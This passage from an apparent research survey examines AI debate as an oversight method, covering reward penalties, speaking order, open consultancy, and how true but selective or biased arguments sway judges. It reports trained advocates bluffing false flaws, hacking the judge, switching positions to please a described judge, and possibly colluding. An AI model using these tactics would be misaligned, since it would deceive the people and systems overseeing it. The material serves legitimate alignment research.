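Numerical claims allow a different kind of check, though it leaves a gap of its own. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a theoretical protocol in which an advocate works through a long computation and states, at each step, the probability that the next bit is 1. If the opponent objects, the judge estimates the probability by sampling, with human judgement as one possible source of the samples. The advocate loses if its figure differs from the estimate by at least

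1 / (4d), where d is 150 × K, rounded up

K measures how much the outcome of the computation can change when the human judgements change slightly. With K = 1, the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. An advocate could shift every figure in the same direction by less than that and never fail the check. Holland and colleagues therefore add a second check, which tests for a discrepancy that persists across a moving window of rounds. Random errors tend to cancel over many rounds, leaving any constant bias easier to detect. The second check leaves less room for such a bias but gives the judge more work.

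### Limiting the length of a critique

DeepMind's word limit combined an instruction with a penalty. The prompt told Bob not to exceed 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the reward fell in proportion to any excess:

Bob's reward = (1 − r) − λ × max(0, n − L)

Here r is the share of votes for Alice, n is the number of words Bob wrote, L is the limit, and λ is the penalty for each word over the limit. If λ were 0.001, a 300-word critique under a 100-word limit would lose 0.2. The extra 200 words would raise Bob's reward only if they won him at least two more of the eight votes. Other rules were stricter. For example, an advocate whose private reasoning was in the wrong format received −1 in place of its reward.

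The limit applied to critiques and rebuttals, but not to Alice's solutions or to anyone's private reasoning. It was meant to stop Bob from winning just by writing more, as he had in early trials. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the advocates.

Accuracy peaked at a similar level under all three word limits. With 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy stayed stable. A shorter limit leaves less room for bluster, but a debater can still make a false accusation in a few words. In the project's blog post, Kenton and colleagues describe Bob insisting, within his limit, that a solution contained a catastrophic and irrefutable flaw.

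A true criticism often needs more space, because the judge has to understand it. In one of his best critiques, written under a 100-word limit, Bob used about 75 words to point out that Alice's minimum was impossible, because a certain cubic equation would then have only one real root where the problem needed three. He was right, but he didn't explain why there was only one. The judge had to work out that the equation could have three real roots at that point only if all three were equal. That would require a particular sum to be 3, but Alice's value was about 3.62. A judge that could not do this algebra would have had to take Bob's word for it, just as with a bluff. Bob still had about 25 words left, so the limit may not have been the only reason he left out the explanation.

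Private reasoning probably makes it easier to work within a short limit. Arcadia Alignment turned it off to save money, so its critic had to search for errors in front of the judge. The critic would often announce several flaws, realise that they were not flaws, and only then find a real one. By then the judge was suspicious of everything it said. Bob could search in private and show the judge only the result.

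### Making false criticism costly

A word limit discourages all criticism, true or false. Some debate researchers have proposed a large penalty that applies only when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This would address bluffing directly, because Bob currently loses nothing by it.

Suppose an accepted criticism gains Bob 0.5, and a criticism that the judge declares spurious costs him 2. Bob's average gain from a criticism that the judge declares spurious with probability s is

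0.5 × (1 − s) − 2 × s

This is positive when s is below 20% and negative above that. The same threshold applies to true and false criticisms because the reward doesn't distinguish between them. If the judge exposes 40% of bluffs and condemns 5% of true criticisms, the penalty works as intended. If the judge instead condemns 25% of true criticisms, Bob does best by saying nothing. The penalty would most discourage true criticisms that are hard to follow.

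Alice would also have a reason to call every critique spurious. She is already instructed to argue against Bob as hard as she can in her rebuttal, and in one published debate she dismissed his critique as "baseless". She was right that time, but the same reward would encourage her to say so even when she was wrong. The penalty is therefore safest where a critique can be checked without relying on the judge's opinion, for example by running a program on the input that the critic claims will break it.

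No published debate training run seems to add a lie detector's score, or any other explicit penalty for dishonesty, to an advocate's loss. Anthropic's 2023 run included a second reward from a model trained to predict which responses people prefer, but this reward did not measure honesty, and later experiments showed that the run did not need it. DeepMind came closer when it rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and Bob learned slowly. Brown, Kirch and colleagues penalised a critic for endorsing false answers, and found that training only slowly removed its habit of endorsing them, especially when the judge was weak.

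The last two experiments both required the right answers. A lie detector might not require them, but it would be another fixed source of reward. Kenton and colleagues suspect in their blog post that strong enough training will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something is added to prevent this. Without such a safeguard, an advocate might learn to write lies that the detector misses.

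### Who speaks last

The order of speeches can reward dishonesty too, as it did when the critic in the concurrent MATH experiment saved its attack for the last speech. One proposed remedy is to have both advocates write their final statements at the same time, without seeing each other's.

If the critic and the proposer wrote their final statements at the same time, the critic couldn't tailor its statement to the proposer's. But it could still make a surprise accusation that the proposer had no chance to answer. Preventing this would require a further rule against raising new points at the end, and the judge would have to recognise and disregard any that appeared.

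The Anthropic project went further by having its advocates write their only speeches at the same time. This kept them from exploiting the order of speaking, but it also kept them from answering an opponent's specific false claims.

DeepMind instead let Alice speak last in its longer debates, and told the judge in its prompt to ignore who had spoken last. Bob still had the advantage of reading her solution before attacking it, which no speaking order could remove because a critic has to read a solution to criticise it.

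## Letting advocates choose what to defend

Rules and instructions can do little to make an advocate sincere if it has to defend a false answer. Irving and colleagues wanted a debate in which "no one is forced to lie", so both advocates choose their own answers and may choose the same one. They did not want to reward an adversary for fooling people, because that would explicitly train it to deceive and because nobody can define in advance what fooling people means.

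An advocate who can choose what to defend can also admit ignorance. In the holiday debate, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and the judge should reward her if she shows that her doubt is justified. An advocate assigned to defend Alaska cannot argue this. The judge has to be strict about such claims, since debate is useless if an advocate can always win by arguing that nobody knows.

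Letting an advocate choose its answer does not guarantee sincerity, because an advocate trying to win may choose the answer that is easiest to convince the judge of. It may also choose in good faith, notice a mistake halfway through, and keep defending its answer because switching means losing. Irving and colleagues considered using a different agent at each step, so that later agents would have no reason to defend earlier agents' errors. But the judge would then have to score every step, which may be harder than judging the whole debate.

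Most experimenters have assigned the sides anyway. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues did so to ensure that one debater argued for the correct answer. They also dropped the rule that a judge must vote against any debater caught in a lie. Irving and colleagues themselves made one player honest and the other a liar in their pixel game. They reasoned that if the honest player can beat any liar, a player who is free to choose does best by being honest.

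Making an advocate commit to its choice also helped the honest player in that game. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but 74.4% when the liar could change its claim and win with any wrong digit.

### Four ways to set the sides

The table assumes that both advocates are copies of one model and therefore tend to hold the same view.

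| Arrangement | What the judge receives | Who argues against its own view |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides assigned | A case for each of two given answers | The copy that gets the answer the model would reject |
| One side chosen, the other assigned | A case for the chosen answer and a case for the alternative | The opponent, if the first advocate chose sincerely |
| Free proposer, critic that always attacks | One answer and an objection to it | The critic, whenever it thinks the answer is right |
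| Two free proposers | Two answers, which are often the same | Neither, unless a different answer looks easier to sell |

When there are only two possible answers, letting one advocate choose does not reduce insincere argument. One copy of the model still has to defend the answer the model would reject, and the choice only determines which copy does so.

### One advocate with a free choice

In *Open consultancy* (2024), AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed letting a lone consultant choose which side to argue, instead of assigning it one at random as earlier experiments had. Roger would train the consultant to argue as convincingly as possible for the side it picks, and use its pick as the final answer. If the best argument for the right answer is more convincing than the best argument for the wrong one, even a consultant whose goal is to mislead people has to pick the right answer to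 earn the most reward.

Roger argued that letting a consultant choose which answer to defend could sometimes work better than debate. In one of his simplified models, arguments for right answers are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction varies a great deal. If the averages for right and wrong answers are 0.2 standard deviations apart, a judge who hears both arguments and accepts the more convincing one is right only about 56% of the time. A consultant that knows the averages but cannot predict the judge's reaction does best by always defending the right answer. The model assumes that hearing two arguments side by side does not change how convincing either one is, which Roger called unrealistic.

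A consultant that chooses which answer to defend can also reason in front of the judge before committing to one. An advocate with an assigned side has an incentive to avoid this, because a long calculation might lead to the other side's answer.

Roger estimated a 70% chance that a consultant trained this way would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on the QuALITY stories, and a 50% chance on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. A commenter objected that the truth may not be more convincing when nobody argues against the lie. An AI could write a plausible proof that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a layperson might accept either. If the false argument is more convincing, a consultant free to choose will defend it every time, whereas one assigned a random side will defend it only half the time.

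Demski's objection to debate also applies here, because a judge that has learned to trust the consultant will accept whatever it says. Roger proposes to fix this by scoring each argument as if the consultant had received its side at random.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one advocate chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it. The researchers assigned these choices after the debates had taken place. They asked the model each question directly, then marked the advocate in their existing transcripts that had defended the model's answer. The model was right on 88% of questions about a hidden article, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

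Open debate used the same transcripts as assigned debate, so it could not make the judge more accurate overall, but it helped the judge reject more of the model's wrong answers. On the hidden articles, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate, probably because they could do well by trusting a consultant that was right 88% of the time. But a judge who trusts the consultant also accepts its wrong answers in the other 12% of cases, where correction matters most for training.

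In the online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' results, Roger pointed out that they had not tested his main question, whether a consultant trained to convince would keep arguing for what it believes. He suggested training such a consultant, then adding a small reward for bad answers to see whether training still favoured honesty.

DeepMind's 2026 run without a critic came close to the first of these experiments, since Alice chose her own answers and was trained to convince a judge. The later fall in her accuracy suggests that an advocate who is free to choose favours true answers only until she finds an easier way to convince the judge. The fall does not show whether Alice knew that her later answers were wrong.

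### Two advocates with the same answer

Giving both advocates a free choice would follow the 2018 proposal most closely. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues left this for future work. In the concurrent MATH experiment, advocates given this choice often presented essentially the same solution. They then agreed if the rules allowed it, and otherwise argued about superficial or irrelevant details.

We would expect two copies of a capable model to often choose the same answer. If each is right on 90% of problems and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81%. The actual share is likely to be higher, because copies tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. When the advocates agree, a zero-sum game still requires a winner, so they have to compete over something other than the answer. The verdict then rewards neater wording or a more confident tone, and the model learns nothing from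 it about which answers are correct.

Irving and colleagues had hoped that honest advocates would compete to find details the other had missed. That could work for a question like where to go on holiday, where there is usually something useful to add. But once both advocates have solved a school mathematics problem, there may be nothing to add.

Agreement is more harmful when both advocates are wrong. If two copies of a model make the same mistake, both can sincerely defend the wrong answer, and the judge never hears the correct one. Assigning each advocate a different answer prevents this whenever one of those answers is correct.

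In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues expected models trained to be truthful to drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. To keep the advocates in disagreement, they required each one to argue consistently with a broader view, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. This rule gave the judge a clear disagreement, but did so by committing one advocate to a larger falsehood than the statement it was defending.

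### Arguing for and against a prior view

Most debate experiments treat defending a wrong answer as lying. Carro and colleagues (2025) instead asked what the advocates believed, and counted a statement as a lie if the speaker believed it was false, even if it was true. By that definition, an advocate assigned a correct answer that it believes is wrong lies when it defends that answer.

Of the 300 questions, 250 were moral scenarios, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. The other 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each had to take a clear position in no more than 50 words, and its most common answer counted as its prior view. The debates used only the 145 questions that all four models answered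 consistently.

Next, the models chose a side to defend. The prompt described a judge whose character clashed with the model's view. For example, a model that put duty ahead of revenge might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. Though free to choose, all four models often abandoned their own view for the side they expected this judge to prefer. They rarely did so when the prompt did not describe the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often as lone consultants, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

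Every model debated every other model. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and did not play the character described to the advocates. All four models did better when they defended their prior views, but by different amounts. In debates where the advocates spoke in turn, Claude was almost as persuasive as o3 when each defended its own view, but Claude's overall rating was much lower because it did badly when arguing against its view. The difference between arguing for and against their own views was smaller for o3 and Gemini. Lone consultants were also more persuasive when they defended their own views, whether or not they had chosen the side.

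This result may be weaker evidence about sincerity than it seems. On a typical question, about 85% of the debate verdicts went to the same side, whichever model defended it, and Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior views played a substantial part. If the judge and all four models think a trainer should not invent qualifications, the advocate who argues this will usually win and will also be defending its own view. Having each model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it does not remove this problem. A better test would compare how well two models that disagree defend the same answer.

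GPT-5 rated models' arguments against their own views as clearer, more relevant and better at using evidence than their arguments for them. It also found that they attacked the opponent slightly more often. Lying may call for more elaborate arguments, or the models may have been defending less popular answers, which need more explanation and evidence because the reader is less likely to agree already. In either case, a well-made argument is not a sign that the advocate believes it, and a judge who rewards good presentation may reward insincere arguments.

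### Whether a prior view is a belief

The four models' answers were very stable. Carro and colleagues measured stability with entropy, which is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and about 1.10 if it is equally likely to choose one side, choose the other, or give no clear answer. The models' averages were between 0.01 and 0.02. But a model could give a stable answer because training taught it the acceptable reply, so stability alone does not show that it believes what it says.

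Some philosophers think a test of a model's beliefs should also check whether those beliefs are accurate, which is impossible for questions with no agreed answer. Other researchers test whether a model keeps its position under pressure. By that standard, the models that switched sides to suit the judge may have held only shallow beliefs. Carro and colleagues reply that the models had instructions to persuade the judge, so they may have switched only to follow those instructions. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that their method of measuring beliefs is relatively weak.

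The study is therefore better evidence about arguing against a usual answer than about lying. Mathematics may offer a more direct test of sincerity in debate training. If a critic concludes in its private reasoning that a solution is correct and then tells the judge it is wrong, researchers can see the contradiction by comparing the two texts, without a separate survey of the critic's beliefs.

### A critic that must oppose a correct answer

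Letting the proposer choose what to defend means it no longer has to lie, but a critic that earns reward only by opposing the proposer still has a reason to lie. This problem gets worse as the proposer improves. If the proposer were right 95% of the time, instead of about 75% as in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 run, the critic would have a wrong answer to attack on only one problem in twenty.

The rules did not force Bob to lie. He could point out a step that Alice had skipped, or confirm her answer and accept a reward of zero. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, the prompt forbade advocates from conceding. Training had much the same effect on Bob as such a rule, so the principle that no one is forced to lie has to apply to the reward as well as the rules. Because Alice and Bob shared weights, the same model that was free to choose its answers was also being trained to attack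 correct ones.

Allowing draws might have given Bob an alternative to trying to win, but in DeepMind's early trials, debates with draws did no better than training Alice alone. Another option is to let the critic choose its position too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic could agree with the proposer, and its opening verdict provided most of the benefit. However, that experiment trained no advocates, so it didn't need a rule for rewarding agreement. If the critic is always rewarded for agreeing, it can approve everything. If it is rewarded only when the answer is right, someone has to know the right answer. If it is rewarded whenever the judge accepts the answer, both advocates gain from fooling the judge together, which is the collusion that Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid.

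In the discussion under *When does debate help a weak judge*, a reader objected that a critic that can choose what to defend is just a "scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help. The reader said researchers should test advocates who oppose each other. The experimenters accepted the description and said they wanted to compare training with zero-sum rewards to training with partly shared ones, though this might be expensive.

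## How true statements can still mislead a judge

An advocate that defends its own view and never says anything false can still mislead the judge by choosing which facts to show. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) isolates this problem in a simple game called feature debate, in which advocates can only reveal true facts.

### A debate in which nobody can lie

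In feature debate, the world is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features. The question also has a number between 0 and 1 as its answer, which depends on some of the features. Both advocates know every feature, and the debate runs as follows:

1. Each advocate gives an answer without seeing the other's.
2. The advocates take turns. In each turn, the speaker reveals the true value of one feature that nobody has shown yet.
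3. After N turns each, the judge calculates the answer it now expects, given the revealed features and how likely it thought each possible world was beforehand.

If f̂ is the judge's final estimate and a₁ and a₂ are the two answers, the first advocate's reward is

u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second receives the negative of that. Each advocate therefore wants the estimate to end up close to its own answer and far from its opponent's. Kovařík and Carey leave lying out of the game because the judge can check one feature per debate. An opponent could point to any false value, so lying would not pay.

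Suppose a judge must estimate the average of six numbers: 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. The true average is 0.65. The judge expects any number it has not seen to be 0.5. One advocate argues for a high average and the other for a low one, and on each turn an advocate must reveal one of the six numbers.

| Turns each | High side shows | Low side shows | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
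| 2 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.65 |

After one turn each, the judge has heard equally from both sides and every statement was true, but the judge's estimate is 0.15 too low. Five of the six numbers are above 0.5, and the judge cannot know that the low side has already used its only low number. The estimate improves later because the low side has only high numbers left to show.

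The judge's error also affects what the advocates learn to answer. If the judge will settle on 0.50, an advocate that gives the true answer of 0.65 loses to one that answers 0.50, so training would teach both advocates to give the wrong answer.

A judge who knows that each side shows its best numbers first can make a better estimate. After two turns each, the two hidden numbers must lie between 0.6 and 0.8, because otherwise an advocate would have shown them. If the judge assumes 0.7 for both, its estimate is about 0.63. After one turn each, the same reasoning shows only that the hidden numbers lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so it doesn't help.

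The result also depends on requiring the low side to reveal something relevant. If it could pass or reveal an irrelevant fact, it would stop after 0.1. The estimate after three turns would then be 0.60, and the high side, acting alone, would need five turns to bring it to 0.65.

### Strong facts, weak facts and too few turns

Kovařík and Carey prove that if each advocate in a feature debate can reveal every relevant feature without help, the best strategy is to give the true answer. If there is even one more relevant feature than an advocate can reveal, the worst-case error is as large as possible.

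The honest side has an especially hard task when many conditions must all hold. Suppose a plan is safe only if ten conditions hold, and the judge gives each an independent 50% chance. All ten do hold, but the honest advocate has only five turns and can prove one condition in each. After five proofs, the judge still gives the plan only a 1 in 32 chance of being safe. The opponent only has to avoid mentioning the other five conditions. The opponent can also use up the honest side's turns by raising true facts that look like serious problems until another fact explains them.

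The prospects are better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each fact then multiplies the odds of the answer by some amount, so the logarithms of the odds add up:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + E₊(N) − E₋(N)

A judge who hears only true statements can still favor the wrong answer if the debate ends before all the evidence is presented. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, ten facts each double the odds of the true answer, and two facts each divide them by four. All twelve facts together give odds of 64 to 1, or a 98% probability for the true answer. If each side has two turns and presents one fact per turn, the judge hears two facts for the true answer and both facts against it, and gives it a probability of only 20%. With five turns each, the opponent runs out of evidence after two, and the probability rises to 67%.

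The judge's error, measured in log-odds, is the difference between the strengths of the evidence that the two sides left out. The judge can still reach the right estimate when a debate omits a lot of evidence, as long as the omissions are equally strong on both sides. If each side presents its facts from strongest to weakest, the judge can also put an upper limit on the effect of the hidden evidence, because none of a side's remaining facts can be stronger than the last one it presented. In the example, a judge who knows that twelve facts matter would realise after two turns each that the remaining eight could still double the odds eight times.

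Kovařík and Carey also consider a judge who can take in only a little at a time. Each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, for instance that it lies in the upper half of its range. If the i-th feature accounts for at most a 1/2ⁱ share of the possible variation in the answer, the error is at most

L / 2^⌊√N⌋

where L is the total variation and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. With L = 1, the limit is 1/8 after nine turns each and 1/32 after 25. A short debate can thus give a nearly correct answer if a few facts carry most of the weight and the judge knows which ones they are.

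A result that depends on who speaks last is a sign that the debate may be inaccurate. If two advocates play perfectly and the judge ends at 0.4 with one order and 0.7 with the other, at least one of those results is wrong by 0.15 or more, which is half the difference. But getting the same result in both orders doesn't prove the debate is accurate. In the six-number example, the order makes no difference, and the estimate after one turn each is still wrong by 0.15.

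### When opposed parties reveal everything

Economists studied the same problem long before AI debate and found that even a single interested party may reveal everything if it can prove what it says. Suppose sellers can either prove the quality of their goods or stay silent. If buyers assume that silent sellers have average goods, every seller with better goods will speak up. The remaining sellers' goods are then worse on average, so the best of those sellers has a reason to speak too, and this continues until only the worst stay silent. As the economists Hagenbach and Saucet explain in *Motivated Skepticism*, this works only if buyers are sceptical when a seller withholds information.

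In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked what a decision-maker gains from competition between interested parties. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant issues and the parties' interests, but it is not enough in general if the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed. When the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, however, competition can reduce or even remove the need for the decision-maker to be knowledgeable and sceptical.

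The six-number example shows why opposition helps. When the judge's estimate is 0.57, the high side can still show 0.8 and 0.7, and gains by doing so. As long as the estimate is wrong, one side has a reason to correct it. Only the limit on turns stops these corrections, and debates between language models usually have strict limits on turns or words.

A zero-sum reward gives AI advocates opposing interests, but competition can be relied on to bring out the relevant facts only if both advocates are able to find them. One advocate may be much better at this than the other. Copies of one model are evenly matched, but they share blind spots, so a fact that both overlook never reaches the judge. Advocates also have no incentive to reveal a fact that helps neither side, such as evidence for a third answer when both are defending wrong ones.

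The facts must also be checkable. A program can check a quotation against a story, but it can't check a critic's claim that a step in a proof is unjustified. When competition between the debaters isn't enough to bring out missing evidence, the judge has to be sceptical about what was left out, but many AI judges too readily accept even the claims they are shown.

A verdict with only two possible outcomes further weakens the incentive to disclose everything. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) notes that a party may not reveal everything when the person it wants to persuade has only a limited number of actions to choose from. A seller who has shown enough for the customer to buy gains nothing by showing more. An advocate that has already convinced a judge to accept its answer likewise has no reason to disclose the rest of the evidence. A reward based on the probability the judge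 assigns to its answer gives it a reason to continue.

### How the order and wording of facts affect the judge

As Holland and colleagues argue, debates can reach the correct verdict using only accurate statements and still differ in what else their transcripts convey. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) measured how language models present facts when they have something to promote. They gave 12 model configurations 160 invented scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Every model summarised each scenario's six facts twice, once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal such as increasing enrolment.

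The goal hardly changed which facts the models included. Even the most affected model left out only about one extra fact in every eleven summaries. The goal changed the order of facts more, moving a favourable fact ahead of an unfavourable one in roughly 4% to 17% of pairs, depending on the model. Every model also used more favourable wording, such as calling a maximum cost "just $8,900".

The models had little need to leave anything out because six short facts fit easily into a summary, but an advocate with a long document and a 150-word limit has to omit nearly everything. The experiment also involved no opponent and no training. Still, it suggests that checking for missing facts would overlook much of the slant in a model's arguments.

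*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether presentation can still sway people when an opponent can respond. The study used four detective stories with known solutions. Two language models argued before a judge who had not read the story. One accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both were told not to invent facts.

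Liu and colleagues prepared one ordinary debate for each story and 64 altered versions, in which one side argued in a style meant to exploit one of four biases: giving too much weight to early information, preferring longer arguments, overlooking faulty logic and trusting technical language. Half of the altered versions favoured the culprit's accuser and half favoured the other side. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

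Overall, the altered style moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the study can't show which biases matter most.

An effect of this size could remove the honest side's advantage. In Carro and colleagues' debates, 57.6% of human judges chose the true statement. A shift of 8.6 points towards the false side would have cut that share to 49%. But Liu and colleagues altered only one side of each debate. If training taught both advocates the same style, the effects might cancel out.

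Judges who had previously judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than the others and no better at resisting the altered style. The same was true of judges familiar with the bias in question. Those who knew detective stories well were right less often than those who did not (42% compared with 58%), although this difference was barely significant. The most confident judges were right less than half the time.

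About 30% of the judges of altered debates correctly identified which side had used the altered style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Distrusting the style did not make them any better at finding the culprit, because the style helped the true side in half of the debates.

Judges in the study were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had only one speaking order, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in the two stories that people found easiest. The difference may therefore come from the stories rather than from the speaking order.

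Liu and colleagues also had six AI models judge the debates. For each model, 32 of the altered versions, half the total, favoured the side it had rejected in the ordinary debate. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 4 of these 32, GPT-5.4 in 23, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 24. These figures exaggerate how easily the models are swayed, because the researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. That selection may also have increased the effect on people.

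People were right only about half the time even in the ordinary debates, partly because Liu and colleagues had picked the innocent suspect whom the story's readers most suspected. They also told the advocates which style to use, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would lead advocates to discover these styles.

### Rewarding balance

An obvious way to reward balance would be to measure it and penalise advocates for a slanted selection. Giannouris and colleagues score emphasis, for example, as

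(T₊ − T₋) / (T₊ + T₋)

where T₊ and T₋ are the amounts of text about favourable and unfavourable facts. A score of 0 means that both receive the same amount. This is a reasonable target in their scenarios, which contain three facts on each side. In the six-number example, it would be a mistake, because equal attention to high and low numbers produced the wrong estimate of 0.50. A balanced transcript should reflect how much evidence there is on each side, and a program could score that only with a labelled list of all the relevant facts.

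*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows how a judge could reward the side with more evidence without seeing all of it. For example, a politician might want to know whether past minimum wage increases tended to raise or lower productivity. One economist could cite 32 cases and the opposing economist 8. The politician has time to check only four from each, and since both can supply four, receiving them doesn't show which side has more.

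The politician can instead announce a random ranking of all possible cases and favour whichever economist presents the higher-ranked one. If each presents a single case, the economist with 32 cases has the top-ranked one 80% of the time. If the ranking covers every possible set of four cases, that economist can choose from 35,960 sets and the other from 70, so the wrong side wins about 0.2% of the time. The ranking has nothing to do with minimum wages, but it works because a side with more evidence is more likely to have whatever the judge asks for.

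The rule assumes that the politician can check each case, that every case counts equally, and that both economists can search all of their own cases. It would favour ten trivial facts over one decisive fact. A language model might also lose because it searched badly, even if more evidence supported its side.

Random selection could also correct more directly for the advocates' choice of evidence. A judge that averaged four of the six numbers, drawn at random, would typically be wrong by about 0.08, the same as after two turns each of debate. But the random errors would average out to zero over many draws, while the judge's estimate after the debate is always too low. Random errors harm training less than systematic ones, so a program could add a few randomly chosen passages to the transcript when the evidence comes from a fixed text. This would help less with a mathematical proof, where the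 judge may learn nothing about the line that matters from a random one.

Another option is to show the judge the full text after some of the training debates and reward each speech for moving the judge closer to its fully informed verdict. This would discourage advocates from presenting some useful evidence. In the six-number example, the high side's 0.9 moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.57, closer to the fully informed estimate of 0.65, and the low side's 0.1 moves it back. The low side would lose reward for showing a true and relevant number, and both advocates would learn to present only evidence for the answer they expected the judge to reach after reading the full text.

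Changing the judge avoids some of these problems. A developer could train the judge on debates about known texts to estimate what each side has left out. The judge in the six-number example did this when it inferred that the hidden numbers lay between 0.6 and 0.8. Such a judge would be wrong whenever an advocate had failed to find its best evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments separately before deciding, but they have not tested this in debates. Kovařík and Carey suggest a second debate about whether an advocate argued fairly, though they warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question.

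Training against an opponent already rewards a kind of balance, as in the sepsis experiment, because an advocate loses if its case fails when the other side adds a fact. An advocate has less reason to choose evidence that would hold up if its opponent is less capable or has too few turns to answer.
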